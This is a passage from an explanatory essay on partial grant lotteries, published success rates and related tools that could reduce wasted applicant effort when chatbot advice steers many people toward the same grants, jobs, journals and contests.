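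Gross and Bergstrom propose a partial lottery. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder picks among those at random. A place in the draw is worth less than a grant, so applicants put less work into qualifying for it. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the value gained per grant in a partial lottery depends only on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, however few of them win.

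The table applies their equations and main example to the simple case in which reviewers judge perfectly. The best possible project is worth 1, and all figures are per funded project.

| | Average value of the project | Research lost to writing proposals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that funds 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Competition that funds 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Competition that funds 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
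| Lottery that funds 5%, drawn from the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

At a 5% success rate, close to that of the latest ERC Starting Grants, the lottery funds weaker projects but gains more than twice as much overall. Gross and Bergstrom chose the example's numbers for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. Less accurate reviewing reduces the waste somewhat, because there is little point in polishing a proposal when reviewers can't tell the best ones apart. Prestige increases the waste, and if researchers also want grants to help them get promoted, a programme with few awards can leave science worse off overall.

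Both the model and the earlier calculation about quicker proposals suggest that AI drafting won't save applicants much time. Gross and Bergstrom note that researchers spent more time on their proposals after an Australian funder halved the length of its application form in 2014.

Several funders use lotteries in some form. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to do so, in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses them to break ties. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent results, from a German programme for innovation in university teaching that draws lots before any review. In 2024, 6,033 people sent the programme an outline of up to 1,500 characters. It drew 500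 of the eligible outlines, received 461 full proposals and funded 152.

Luebber and colleagues estimate that writing, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who intended to send a full proposal had done so. This 68% saving is based on self-reported hours and intentions. Women's share of applicants rose from 41% to 45% after the lottery began, but the lottery replaced a first-come, first-served system, so the rise is weak evidence of how lotteries compare with ordinary review. Applicants were almost evenly split between preferring the lottery and preferring ordinary review. They liked the lottery's lighter workload but thought ordinary review was fairer and better at picking good projects.

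Drawing lots first also goes further than Gross and Bergstrom's proposal, because it gives a weak outline the same chance as a brilliant one. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an outline and 72 on a full proposal, but there were so many more outlines that, based on these averages, they took nearly twice as many hours in total.

A lottery makes a crowd of applicants less wasteful, which is useful where the organiser can't prevent one. It doesn't spread applicants over different funders, and it could even draw a larger crowd, since an adviser can truthfully tell everyone that entering takes little work.

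### Publishing the odds

Organisers could also publish how many people have applied, what share succeed and how long decisions take, in a form that chatbots can read. This costs little and is meant to reduce the concentration of applications on the same options. It is the only one of these tools that would directly improve the chatbots' advice.

Letting applicants see the competition should help most where people can apply to only a few places. In the market of 100 people and 100 single-place openings, 63 places fill if each person sends one application without seeing where others applied, but people who could see every empty opening and respond in turn could fill all 100. With six applications each, as in the capped job market above, nearly all the jobs fill even without this information. Arnosti and colleagues likewise found that it made little difference in their model, which assumes many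 applications per person.

Success rates are easier to publish than live counts but go out of date quickly. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the NIH funding rate fell from 27% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 for established investigators, and from 26% to 19% for researchers within ten years of their degree. An adviser using the 2024 rates in 2025 would have overstated people's chances by more than a third. Even so, separate rates for different kinds of applicant are more useful than one average, since a call may have a high success rate only because weak applicants stay away.

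How long a journal takes to decide matters to authors as much as their odds of acceptance. A journal that accepts 10% of papers and takes six months to decide delays nine in ten authors by half a year. One that accepts 15% and decides in three weeks may be a better first choice, even if it is slightly less prestigious. Authors can rarely find a journal's acceptance rate and decision time in one place.

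As with the delayed figures discussed earlier, the danger is that everybody acts on the same number at once. Suppose a small foundation gives 50 grants to 250 applicants, a success rate of 20%, while a famous funder's rate is 5%. If a chatbot uses these rates to recommend the foundation and 1,000 more researchers apply, the foundation's rate falls to 4%, below the famous funder's.

Facebook's job seekers didn't overshoot when they saw applicant numbers, but they responded only slightly and at different times. A chatbot used by most applicants could move far more people at once. Organisers can reduce the risk by updating counts while people can still change their minds. For example, a funder could ask for a one-page notice of intent, publish how many it received, and let people drop out before they write the full proposal.

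### Which tool suits which opening

For jobs, signals are the most promising option where a central body runs the market, as in medicine and academic economics. Most employers have no such body, but a large job board could issue signals and show applicant counts while a vacancy is open. A board-wide cap on applications would need to be high enough that people still apply to lesser-known employers. Lotteries make little sense for hiring, because an employer wants a particular person and can stop reading applications once it has found one.

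The main problem with journals is the time authors lose to a poor first choice, so publishing acceptance rates and decision times would help most. A cap on submissions per author is a reasonable extra defence against a few very prolific people. Submission fees would need waivers for authors without funding.

The case for a partial lottery is strongest for grants, especially when far more proposals deserve money than can get it. A short first-stage proposal would save more effort than a cap on applications, which affects few applicants. Smaller funders have the most to gain from publishing their success rates, since a chatbot without that information is unlikely to recommend them over a famous programme.

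Entrants in an innovation contest put their effort into the work the organiser wants, so a lottery would remove the reason to do it well. The TopCoder results described earlier suggest keeping the number of entrants small for routine problems and leaving entry open for uncertain ones. A platform that runs several contests can also divide entrants among them, as TopCoder did when it assigned programmers at random to groups of competitors. This spreads entrants evenly even if they all followed the same chatbot's advice.
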